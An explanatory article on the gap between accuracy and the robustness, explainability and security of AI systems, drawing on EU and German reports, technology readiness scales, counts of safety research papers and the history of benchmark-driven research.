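# Why robustness, explainability and cybersecurity lag behind accuracy in AI research

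## What is the maturity gap, and how can it be measured?

The maturity gap in AI is the difference between how well researchers can make a model accurate and how well they can make it robust, explainable and secure. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs are right on test cases like those its developers trained it for. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs change, whether by accident or on purpose. Explainability is how well people can understand why a model gave an output. AI cybersecurity means protecting AI systems from people who try to alter, misuse or steal from them. A method matures as it moves from early research towards accepted, testable, routine practice.

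*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), explained what the proposed act's cybersecurity requirement would mean for high-risk systems. The JRC wrote that AI research "has focused primarily on improving the accuracy of models", while methods for robustness, explainability and cybersecurity were at earlier stages.

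In the JRC report *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) had already described a gap between what research had delivered and what society could legitimately expect. They credited scientists with starting early on technical solutions, but warned that AI's rapid progress should not hide the lack of efficient measures against its risks. Checking these expert judgements requires knowing what each property means for a particular system and what would count as progress on it.

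### Four properties of one classifier

A traffic-sign classifier, for example, is software in a car that receives a camera image of a sign and outputs a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50".

An image classifier's accuracy is easy to measure. Developers train it on part of a collection of labelled photographs, then count how many of the rest it labels correctly. If it labels 9,900 of 10,000 correctly, its accuracy is 99%. Anyone with the same classifier and photographs should get the same number. But that number only describes accuracy on photographs like those in the collection.

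Robustness concerns whether a model still labels a sign correctly when snow covers half of it, when the camera lens ages, or when somebody has tampered with the scene. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which someone puts a specially designed sticker on a stop marking on the road. The car's camera sees both the marking and the sticker, but the recognition system misreads the scene and the car drives on as if there were no stop. The altered scene is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

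Putting a number on robustness takes more decisions than putting one on accuracy. The usual figure for deliberate changes is robust accuracy, the share of test cases a model still gets right under the worst change allowed. Somebody has to say what is allowed. Suppose the rule permits any sticker that covers up to 5% of the sign. A photograph then counts as correct only if no such sticker, of any pattern and in any position, produces a wrong label. Written out for n test images:

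- accuracy = (number of images with the right label) / n
- robust accuracy = (number of images with the right label under every permitted change) / n

Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on the same images, because the permitted changes include leaving the sign alone. It is also much harder to establish, because testers cannot try every sticker. If they find one that fools the system, they have proved a failure, but if they find none, they may not have searched well enough. Berghoff and colleagues point out more generally that such systems have too many possible inputs to test them all.

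Suppose the classifier labels a sign correctly and an engineer wants to know why. It may have read the numerals, or it may have learned that signs of this kind usually stand in front of a motorway barrier and relied on the barrier instead. Hamon and colleagues note that machine learning is good at extracting correlations from data, but with no strong guarantee that they correspond to causes. Relying on the barrier would not reduce the classifier's accuracy until the car met the sign on a country road. Explainability would let the engineer catch the problem earlier. She can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Or she can keep a complex model and apply a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the output afterwards.

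The teaching text *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* defines cybersecurity as protecting computer systems, including AI models, from deliberate interference by external actors. An attacker might slip mislabelled photographs into the traffic-sign classifier's training data, which is called data poisoning. A competitor might send the classifier thousands of images and use its answers to build a copy. Neither attack shows up in an accuracy test on clean photographs.

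Adversarial attacks belong under both robustness and cybersecurity, and sources classify them differently. Berghoff and colleagues put them under security and keep "robustness" for natural variation. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the two words as legal terms in the AI Act and conclude that both require resilience against disruptions to performance. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out a narrow view of AI cybersecurity (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and a broad one that also includes trustworthiness. On the broad view, most of the maturity gap is a cybersecurity gap. "Robustness" scores from two studies may therefore not cover the same thing, and the first thing to check is how each study classifies adversarial examples.

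### Three families of model

The Joint Research Centre distinguished three families of AI, which would approach the traffic-sign task differently. In traditional machine learning, engineers prepare features, such as the share of red in the image or the number of corners, and a model like a decision tree or a linear regression uses them as input. In deep learning, a neural network with many layers learns its own features from the raw pixels. Large-scale models, which include language models and the agents built on them, are very large neural networks trained on very large datasets. One that accepts images could label the sign without being trained specifically on traffic signs.

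The JRC judged that open problems cluster in the newest family. It also concluded that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies might be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement.

Newer models may have more open problems because researchers have had less time with them, in which case the gap should shrink by itself. Or the problems may come from size and complexity, which have also grown over time. A small network presented at the workshop behind the paper by Berghoff and colleagues is useful for comparing these explanations because it is both new and simple. Researchers from Vienna and MIT used wiring patterns from a threadworm's nervous system to build a controller of 19 artificial neurons that keeps a car in its lane. The control network was about a thousand times smaller than those in comparable deep learning systems. The researchers could identify what each neuron contributed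 to a steering decision, and the network handled noisy images better than the larger systems.

That only modestly favours complexity over novelty as the explanation, because the evidence covers one task and comes from the speaker's own account. The 19 neurons also did not process images of the road themselves. They received 32 signals from a conventional deep network that did.

### Technology readiness levels

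NASA introduced technology readiness levels to compare the maturity of different space technologies, and the European Commission adapted them for its research funding. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), another JRC report, describes the nine levels and applies them to AI.

Levels 1 to 4 cover laboratory work. Researchers observe a basic principle (level 1), formulate an application (level 2), show by experiment that it can work (level 3), and get the components working together in the lab (level 4). Work at levels 5 and 6 takes place in conditions that imitate the real ones. At level 7 a prototype runs in its real setting, at level 8 the finished system passes its qualification tests, and at level 9 it has worked successfully in actual use. A traffic-sign classifier with 99% accuracy on a public photograph collection would be at about level 3, and would stay there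 even if its accuracy rose to 99.9%.

This is hard to apply to AI because readiness depends on how much one expects of the technology. A robot vacuum cleaner that roams the floor has reached level 9, but a robot that also lifts objects, puts them back and works around pets and people is at a far lower level. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore plot readiness against generality, and find high readiness only for narrow abilities. They define generality mainly by how many situations a technology covers and how varied the conditions are within them, including noise and poor information. They associate the variety of conditions with robustness.

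Robustness is part of the description of what is being graded, not something the scale grades, so a company can raise its readiness level by promising less. The same sign classifier might reach level 9 for clean signs in daylight and level 5 for all signs in all weather. Both grades would be accurate, but a buyer who hears only "level 9" learns little about robustness. The grades are also based on each technology's best performer, on the argument that digital techniques spread quickly, so the results describe only the most advanced work.

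Others have found the scale a poor fit for more basic reasons. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, review the alternatives and note that the original levels assume deterministic hardware and software. AI systems depend on data, behave partly at random, and are sensitive to distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. A system that passed in the laboratory may therefore degrade unpredictably outside it. The review also covers work on national security by Browne and colleagues, who require systems to meet five further conditions to reach the usual levels, including data readiness, governance and justified confidence. In their case studies, commercially mature systems at level 9 could drop to level 1. This shows how much the grade depends on what assessors choose to count, but the drop cannot be attributed entirely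 to robustness, explainability or security, because the five conditions also cover other factors.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the readiness scale to machine learning and shows when in a project each property gets attention. The scale has ten levels, from 0 to 9, with a review at the end of each. Teams can start using public benchmarks, which are shared tests with a fixed scoring rule, at level 2. At level 4 the team measures performance on real data, and reviewers consider security and privacy. Level 5 is the handoff from research to product development. Only at level 6, when engineers turn the code into a product, does the framework include dedicated work on whether the model withstands changes in the data between development and deployment and, where users need explanations, whether those explanations are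 faithful to the model.

This order makes sense for a company. But a research project can stop at level 2 or 3 with a good benchmark score and a publication, without anyone having to run the level 6 tests. Lavin and colleagues add that organisations commonly skip level 5.

They also hold that a system is only as ready as its least ready component. Applying that rule to properties as well as components would expose the maturity gap, because an accurate classifier with weak security would be rated only as mature as its security. The scale that Vasquez and colleagues propose comes close to this. It caps a system's level when there is evidence of a deficiency in any of six dimensions: the specification, the existence of data, its quality, its legality, expert knowledge, and the maturity of the algorithm. Robustness, explainability and security have no cap of their own, although level 9 does require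 monitoring for data drift. Readiness levels are good at showing how close a system is to use, but they were not designed to compare its properties.

### The Certification Readiness Matrix

The Certification Readiness Matrix compares aspects of AI systems by their auditability, meaning how far an inspector could check a given aspect at a given stage of the system's life. Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), published it in May 2022 with TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies, and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. Berghoff and colleagues developed it from a one-day workshop with ten talks in October 2021.

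The rows of the matrix cover the phases of the system's life cycle, from planning through data collection, training and evaluation to operation, and the system's place in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. The columns are seven technical aspects. Each cell can take a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability).

| Aspect | What an auditor would check | Auditability in 2022 |
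|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Records of design decisions, data, training and operation | Among the highest |
| Risk management | Whether the organisation identifies, ranks and reduces risks | Among the highest |
| Performance | Results on the relevant metrics | High in part |
| Security | Resistance to attacks, including poisoning and adversarial inputs | Most work still open |
| Safety | Protection of people, organisations and property from harm | Most work still open |
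| Robustness | Behaviour under natural variation, including situations absent from training | Most work still open |
| Interpretability and explainability | Whether people can understand how the system decides | Most work still open |

This agrees with the JRC's claim about the three properties, but the matrix shows a sharper contrast between checking an organisation's records and checking how a neural network behaves. The aspects that scored best are those auditors already knew how to handle from ordinary software and management audits, which inspect documents and procedures. Performance, the column closest to accuracy, only partly matched those scores.

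The talks explain the low scores. A speaker on camera systems for cars reported that there was no generally agreed way to assess the robustness of neural networks, and thought that definitions based on the worst case might be too conservative. A speaker on biometrics explained that existing certification schemes did not fully cover weaknesses specific to machine learning, so a face or fingerprint system with very few false acceptances and anti-spoofing measures could pass its performance tests and still be open to adversarial attack. However, the inspection company TÜV Austria already had a catalogue for assessing and certifying low-risk applications of supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples.

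The authors asked readers not to overrate the scores, because they had not worked out what a system must show to earn a given score and had relied on intuition and experience. They scored the application in each talk, then took the highest score for each cell to show what was possible in principle. A cell could therefore score well because of one application, even if the others did badly. They withheld the matrices for individual talks to avoid misunderstandings, so outsiders cannot check the aggregation. The speakers also had not prepared their talks with the matrix in mind, since its layout came later.

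The matrix has two further limits as evidence for the JRC's claim. The paper concentrates on neural networks, so the matrix doesn't compare the three families of model. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Hamon and Junklewitz, who wrote the JRC's 2020 report with Sanchez, are among the matrix's authors. The ranking of the columns is still credible because it follows from which audit methods existed, but it is better not to rely on the individual numbers.

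The plan was to write proper scoring requirements within a year and then update the matrix, so that it could track progress until the AI Act applied. Neither step seems to have happened. In slides from June 2023, BSI (2023) still pointed to the May 2022 version, although the agency had ideas for more dimensions, including the conditions of each use case. It described audit methods and tools as either non-existent or not yet practical enough. BSI has since published a draft audit framework, A5, which was open for comment until 31 August 2026. usd's *A5* (2026), an article by a security consultancy, describes it as the agency's first set of criteria and methods for systematically assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. A5 can help to decide whether one system meets a set of criteria, but it does not grade the state of the field. The matrix therefore remains a single measurement, taken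 before ChatGPT appeared, and there is no second one to show whether the gap has grown or closed.

### Three meanings of "immature"

A score of 2 out of 10 in the robustness column would not by itself show what was wrong, because "immature" can mean at least three things, which need different remedies.

The maturity gap can mean that no method works. Adversarial stickers are close to this case, since Berghoff and colleagues report that defences against such attacks can usually secure a model only to a limited extent. Stricter inspection would confirm the weakness, but fixing it requires more research.

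A maturity gap can also mean that no accepted test exists. Developers of car cameras use techniques meant to improve robustness, such as flipping and rotating training images to add variety. In 2021 they had no agreed procedure for showing how much these techniques achieve, and the speaker on car cameras expected such a procedure to speed up certification considerably. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) note that the harmonised standards meant to show compliance with the AI Act are also not fully developed. Even the part on logging, which concerns traceability, was a draft in July 2026, according to the entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. Creating a missing test takes measurement science and agreement among experts, which is slower and less glamorous work than inventing a defence.

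Alternatively, working methods may exist that developers don't use. Lavin and colleagues describe machine learning development as typically rushed, with teams training and testing models on a handful of curated datasets without safeguards for future scenarios. Checking a model against data from a new setting requires time, money and somebody who insists on it, but no scientific breakthrough, so the remedy lies in incentives, management and enforcement.

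The three problems reinforce each other. Without an accepted test, a developer cannot tell a good defence from a useless one, and so may conclude that no method works when one does, or fail to notice that none does. A customer cannot write a requirement into a contract if nobody can measure it, so methods that work may go unused.

These senses of immaturity also correspond roughly to different kinds of evidence. The JRC's statement about research priorities is mainly about missing methods, the Certification Readiness Matrix grades tests, and readiness levels track a system's progress toward use. A low grade on one does not establish a low grade on another, and the same property can be immature in different senses for two teams working on the same task. If a short decision tree would recognise the signs well enough but the engineers choose a deep network for an extra point of accuracy, their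 explainability problem comes from not using a method they already have. If no tree can do the job from camera images, they need a way to explain the deep network, and whether a reliable one exists is a research question.

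## How much research goes into robustness, explainability and security?

The JRC's claim that AI research has concentrated on accuracy is partly about quantity, and several groups have counted relevant papers. Their figures for work on safety, security and related topics range from under 1% to about 16% of the general AI research they examined. The figures differ mostly because the groups counted different things and divided by different totals.

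### Conference papers

Much of the most influential AI research appears at a few large annual conferences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six of them. In 2025, these papers made up about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences (AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Stanford HAI describes the share as flat since 2019, although AAAI's was around 13% as recently as 2024.

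The number of responsible AI papers across all six conferences, which include two specialist ones on ethics and fairness, rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, a factor of 4.6. But NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted about 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so responsible AI grew roughly as fast as the field.

Responsible AI is also broader than robustness, explainability and security. Stanford HAI counted 641 papers on security and safety in 2025, 462 on fairness and bias, 405 on transparency and explainability, and 248 on privacy and data governance. It did not count robustness separately. The counts add up to more than the total of 1,521 papers because one paper can fall under several topics. If the general conferences had the same mix of topics as all six conferences combined, transparency and explainability would account for about 2% of their papers, and security and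 safety for about 3%. These estimates are rough because fairness makes up a larger share of papers at the specialist conferences.

Security and safety papers more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 276 to 641, while transparency and explainability papers rose only from 393 to 405. Part of the difference could be due to vocabulary, because a keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and researchers who study the inner workings of language models may not describe their work as explainability.

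A second count, from 2026, shows a very different trend. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. "AI safety" here means work on the most advanced models and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

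The 8.3% happens to match Stanford HAI's 8%, but the two groups counted different sets of papers. Stanford HAI would normally count a 2019 paper on explaining an image classifier as responsible AI. The second group would probably put it under explainable AI, and a paper on fairer credit scoring would go under ethics and fairness. These separate categories help explain why the second count starts with only nine safety papers. Some of its topics, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, barely existed at these conferences in the early years. Conversely, a paper on training a chatbot to follow human preferences could count as safety without containing any of Stanford HAI's keywords.

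Both trends can therefore be real. Plausibly, the share of research devoted to making AI trustworthy has hardly changed, while much of that research has moved from older models to large language models. Confirming this would require applying both methods to the same papers. The source for the second count also describes the boundary between safety and its neighbouring classes as fuzzy.

Only some of the papers in the safety class concern robustness, explainability or security. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers over the whole period, followed by alignment training, which tries to make models act as their developers intend, with 457. Another 298 papers are on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and 199 on safeguards. Without alignment training, these topics total 1,440 papers, or 2.6% of all accepted papers. The true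 share for robustness, explainability and security must be higher, because the class for reliability and explainable AI includes more work of this kind.

### A rising share and a growing distance

The second count also shows how a gap can narrow on one measure and widen on another.

| | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 9 | 744 | 83 times as many |
| All other papers | 2,692 | 11,505 | 4.3 times as many |
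| Other papers for each safety paper | 299 | 15 | Much lower |
| Other papers minus safety papers | 2,683 | 10,761 | 4 times as large |

Safety research grew far faster, but from almost nothing. The three conferences accepted 9,548 more papers in 2025 than in 2019, and only 735 of the additional papers, about 8%, were on safety. Safety's share of all papers is the better measure of priorities, and it improved a great deal. The absolute numbers are more relevant to the worry that new capabilities arrive faster than anyone can examine them. Counting papers is a poor way to measure either, though, because one good testing method can serve hundreds of models.

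A low share for safety doesn't establish that the remaining 90% or so of papers are about accuracy. "All other papers" includes the reliability, explainability and fairness papers that the count puts in separate classes. Even the general capabilities class would only roughly measure accuracy research, because it also covers work on making models faster or cheaper, on mathematical theory and on new applications. Single papers can also cover both accuracy and safety, since a paper about a more accurate model may include a robustness test, and a paper about a defence will usually report how the defence affects accuracy.

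### The wider literature

Conferences are a selective sample, but the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers a much larger body of articles with English titles and abstracts. The observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over the period, but AI safety still made up about 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* had reported the same 2% from an earlier edition of the data.

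The Emerging Technology Observatory's definition suits this question better than the conference counts do. Its staff labelled articles by hand and used those labels to develop a classifier. The definition covers robustness to deliberate and natural changes, explainability, monitoring, alignment and unwanted bias, but leaves out most work on privacy. Under the staff's guidelines, an article is less likely to qualify if it relies heavily on benchmark gains to show its value, so the classifier may miss some technical work on robustness. The observatory also warns of false positives and treats all its totals as estimates.

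Newer data, for 2019 to 2024, imply a somewhat higher share. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and puts them at 21% of the world total, which makes the total about 56,000. The same calculation for all AI articles gives roughly 1.85 million, so safety comes to about 3%. The rise from 2% to 3% is not good evidence of a trend, because the observatory evidently revised its data between editions. In the previous edition, 30% of 45,000 safety articles had American authors, or about 13,500. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised that number, but it fell to 11,829.

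For comparison, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same six years and more than 130,000 on large language models. Applied work like this probably explains much of the difference between 3% of all articles and 8% at the general conferences. A hospital team that trains a model to read scans publishes an AI article but has no particular reason to publish one on robustness.

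Attacks on AI models and defences against them, a field known as adversarial machine learning, have a separate entry. Musser, Spring and colleagues reported the best-known older estimate after a 2022 workshop of security, legal and AI experts. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) they wrote that the field made up less than 1% of academic AI research "by some counts". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning* page now implies about 33,000 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 1.8%. The definitions differ, so this doesn't show that the share has doubled. Growth rates suggest the opposite for most of the countries that appear in all three of the observatory's lists:

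| Country | Safety as a share of its AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety | Growth in adversarial machine learning | Growth in all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 66% | −9% | 35% |
| China | 1.5% | 365% | 105% | 119% |
| Germany | 3.9% | 139% | −13% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 119% | 23% | 48% |
| India | 1.2% | 1,481% | 395% | 212% |
| Canada | 3.4% | 137% | 42% | 43% |
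| Japan | 1.6% | 130% | 12% | 14% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research in all seven countries. Adversarial machine learning grew more slowly than AI research in six, and it shrank in the United States and Germany. A single total for "safety" would hide this difference. The trend in adversarial machine learning also seems inconsistent with the rapid growth of security and safety papers at the conferences, although Stanford HAI's category covers much more than attacks and defences.

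The older robustness literature was also lopsided towards adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by the work they cited, then checked samples by hand. They found three groups largely about robustness, with 6,154 papers in total, and two about interpretability, with 5,004. One of the robustness groups, almost entirely about adversarial examples, contained 4,406 of the 6,154 papers. The robustness groups contained almost no papers from before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017.

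Musser and colleagues made a similar complaint about research on attacks, much of which assumed, for instance, that an attacker could change individual pixels in an image. That may be unrealistic outside a laboratory. But part of the imbalance that Toner and Acharya found comes from their method. They left "distributional shift" off their list of search terms because researchers use the phrase in many areas of machine learning. Work on snow-covered signs and ageing cameras is therefore harder to count than work on adversarial stickers, and these figures don't show that it hardly exists.

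### Companies and universities

Safety and reliability research made up a larger share of generative AI papers from five companies (16%) than from six American universities (12%), according to Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* examined 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by these universities and by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they credited each institution in proportion to its authors, so a company that supplied two of a paper's four authors received half a paper.

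These shares are higher than most of the general figures above, probably because the sample covers only generative AI and a few leading institutions, and because the definition includes policy research. The observatory's data also show higher shares at some leading companies. Safety accounts for about 7% of Microsoft's and Meta's AI articles and 9% of IBM's, compared with 4.5% for the United States as a whole. The share is only about 5% at Tencent and 3% at Alibaba.

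Companies and universities differ more in the topics they study. Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Neither group wrote much about what happens after release. Papers on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion made up 4% of company output and 6% of university output. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the safeguards companies place around a model. This omission is important for robustness because models in use receive inputs that their developers did not foresee, and the companies hold most of the records of what then goes wrong.

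Company papers in the sample averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, so the topics companies choose may shape the field more than their number of papers suggests. Public papers are also becoming a less complete record of company research. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that company publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and noted reports that DeepMind might be holding research back for competitive reasons.

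Evidence on how individual companies' priorities have changed is weaker still. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 378 publications from three companies from their titles alone. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But the sample mixed blog posts from two companies with a full index of papers from the third, and Anthropic's fall could mean that its product teams had begun to publish more.

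### Money, staff and computing power

Data on the resources companies put into this research is scarcer than data on papers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated from public information that safety teams made up under 5% of all staff at one large AI company, under 3% at two others, under 2% at a fourth and under 1% at a fifth. These figures are compatible with a 16% share of papers, because most employees of a large company, such as salespeople and product engineers, don't publish research. The estimates may also leave out people who work on security or reliability in other teams.

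The available spending figures mostly cover companies that use AI. In a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, $25 million is less than 0.1%. The spending also includes legal services, recruitment and bought-in software, so it is a poor measure of research spending.

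In the same survey, 71% of organisations said they were actively reducing the risk of inaccuracy in AI, 61% cybersecurity risks and 23% explainability risks. The figure for inaccuracy had risen by 16 percentage points in a year, while the figure for explainability had fallen by three. Robustness was not on the list of risks, and "cybersecurity" may include ordinary computer security as well as attacks on models. Still, the businesses that would buy more explainable AI appear to care much more about accuracy.

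There seem to be no comparable public figures for computing power. They would be especially useful for large-scale models, since a team with many researchers but few chips cannot test a defence on the largest systems.

### Attention and progress

All these figures measure research attention, which doesn't always lead to much progress. Toner and Acharya found thousands of papers on adversarial examples that had appeared by 2021, yet the defences that Berghoff and colleagues described a year later were still only partly effective. A problem may attract many papers because nobody has been able to solve it.

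A fall in the number of papers is just as ambiguous. Once a method becomes routine, engineers can use it without publishing anything, so a mature field may produce less research than an immature one. The 9% decline in American work on adversarial machine learning could mean researchers had solved the easier problems or given up on the harder ones. They could also have moved on to jailbreaks, prompts that make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and stopped calling their work adversarial machine learning.

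## Why did research organise itself around accuracy?

AI researchers began to judge their work mainly by test scores in the late 1980s, partly because a funding agency needed a way to check their progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how early researchers promised machine translation and object recognition within months or years and never came close. In 1966, for instance, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. After such disappointments and substantial cuts in government funding, staff at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had to work out whether the research was getting anywhere.

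### The common task method

DARPA settled on the common task method, which replaced grand claims with narrow contests that a computer could score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Frederick Jelinek with driving its development from the mid-1980s. It soon became standard in speech recognition and machine translation. A contest for traffic-sign classifiers would work like this:

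1. The organiser defines the task and publishes a shared dataset, such as 50,000 photographs of signs with the correct labels.
2. The organiser keeps back another 10,000 labelled photographs as a hidden test set. A model that has merely memorised the published photographs gains nothing from doing so.
3. Competitors submit their models, and a program scores each one by a fixed rule, such as the share of test photographs it labels correctly.
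4. The organiser publishes a ranking, or leaderboard, which tells everyone what score to beat.

This makes progress very easy to show. A newcomer with a better score doesn't need a reputation, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is or understand why the winning model works. A funder can compare this year's number with last year's. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts this with peer review and citation, the usual way scientists reach agreement, which is gradual and takes several values into account.

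The score also has a sound statistical basis. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which it is a good estimate of a model's accuracy on new cases: the test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent samples from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. With 10,000 photographs and an accuracy of 99%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so another model that scores 99.1% may be slightly better or may have scored higher by chance.

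Accuracy suits this format because people can agree in advance on the correct label for each photograph of a sign. An organiser usually has no agreed answer for why a classifier chose "stop", and so has nothing to score an explanation against. A fixed test is also a weak measure of security, because a real attacker can try attacks it doesn't include. Organisers can run contests for robustness, but they first have to decide which changes to the photographs to test.

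### ImageNet

The most influential contest of this kind used ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled images. The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and models had to sort images into 1,000 classes. A model could give five labels for each image and got full credit if one of them was right.

The lowest error rate fell only from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and no entry in either year used deep learning. In 2012 a single team entered a deep network, AlexNet, and won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) reports that nearly all entries were deep learning models by 2014. The error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015.

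Before AlexNet, many researchers looked down on deep learning. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls this stigma and doubts that researchers would have changed their minds so soon without a striking result on a benchmark that everyone understood. AlexNet's result settled a long argument quickly, which helps to explain why researchers trust benchmarks.

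But the contest settled the argument on accuracy alone, since the organisers did not score whether anyone could explain AlexNet's answers or how easily someone could fool it. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace today's concentration on ever-larger deep networks to benchmarking. They credit it with great scientific and technical achievements, but hold that it kept AI from overcoming long-standing problems with explainability, among other things. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several rival approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, because developers could reliably raise a deep network's score by making it larger.

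On this account, the contests postponed work on explainability and also helped move the field to deep networks, which are harder to explain. It is difficult to say how much of this shift the benchmarks caused, since deep networks also proved more useful for many practical tasks, and researchers might have switched to them anyway.

### What influential papers value

The best-known evidence on researchers' priorities comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, in which Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what the field cares about.

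The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and recorded every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, and added new values as they found them. They then merged near-synonyms, such as "accuracy" and "state of the art" under "performance", and ended up with 59 values and more than 3,500 annotated sentences. Two people annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of individual decisions. Agreement on the values in each paper was only moderate after correcting for chance, but agreement on which values were most common overall was much stronger.

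| Value or topic | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Any mention of a need in society | 32% |
| Any mention of possible negative effects | 2% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Birhane and colleagues found that papers usually based claims of generalisation on good performance on several datasets or tasks, and rarely justified the choice of datasets, so these claims don't necessarily show robustness. They also found that authors used words like "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy.

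Robustness and security each appeared in at least 20 of the annotated sentences, while no value labelled explainability or interpretability reached that number. "Understanding" did, but it referred to researchers' own understanding. The study also counts some robustness research as performance research, since one of its examples of the performance value is a sentence about a method that achieves high robust accuracy. The 96% therefore shows that nearly all influential authors justified their work with a score, but not that they all worked on ordinary accuracy.

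A larger study shows that other areas of computer science share this habit. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used lists of telltale words to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Papers in computer architecture and operating systems also stressed performance, along with efficiency. The ten values did not include robustness, explainability or security, so the study doesn't measure how often authors appealed to them.

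### Academics, companies and public funders

After their 2022 workshop, Musser and colleagues wrote that the incentives of academics, industry professionals and government researchers all encourage, "to some extent", a fixation on small gains in summary performance metrics. This is expert opinion, and they offered no measurements to support it. The claim is more convincing for some of the three groups than for others.

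Academics have a strong incentive to pursue accuracy. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes state-of-the-art performance, meaning a better score than any earlier system, as a key factor in peer review. Birhane and colleagues add that some reviewers consider it necessary. Koch and Peterson argue that if high-status publication depends on such results, a researcher's safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. A researcher who proposes a better kind of explanation has a harder job, because she must persuade reviewers both that her method works and that her way of measuring its success is valid.

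The leaderboard gains that get rewarded may not be real. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* cites a review of the leaderboard for MS MARCO, a benchmark for search and question answering, which found no statistically significant difference between the top three models. But accuracy isn't the only route to publication. *Position* (2026), an essay on what machine learning should reward, criticises intricate theorems as well as marginal leaderboard gains.

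Companies have a different reason to favour performance, which is that customers can see it. A hospital can try a diagnostic model on its own past cases and count the mistakes. But it can't easily tell whether someone tampered with the training data, or how hard it would be for an attacker to fool the model. If two products look equally accurate, the one whose developer spent heavily on defences will seem no better and may cost more.

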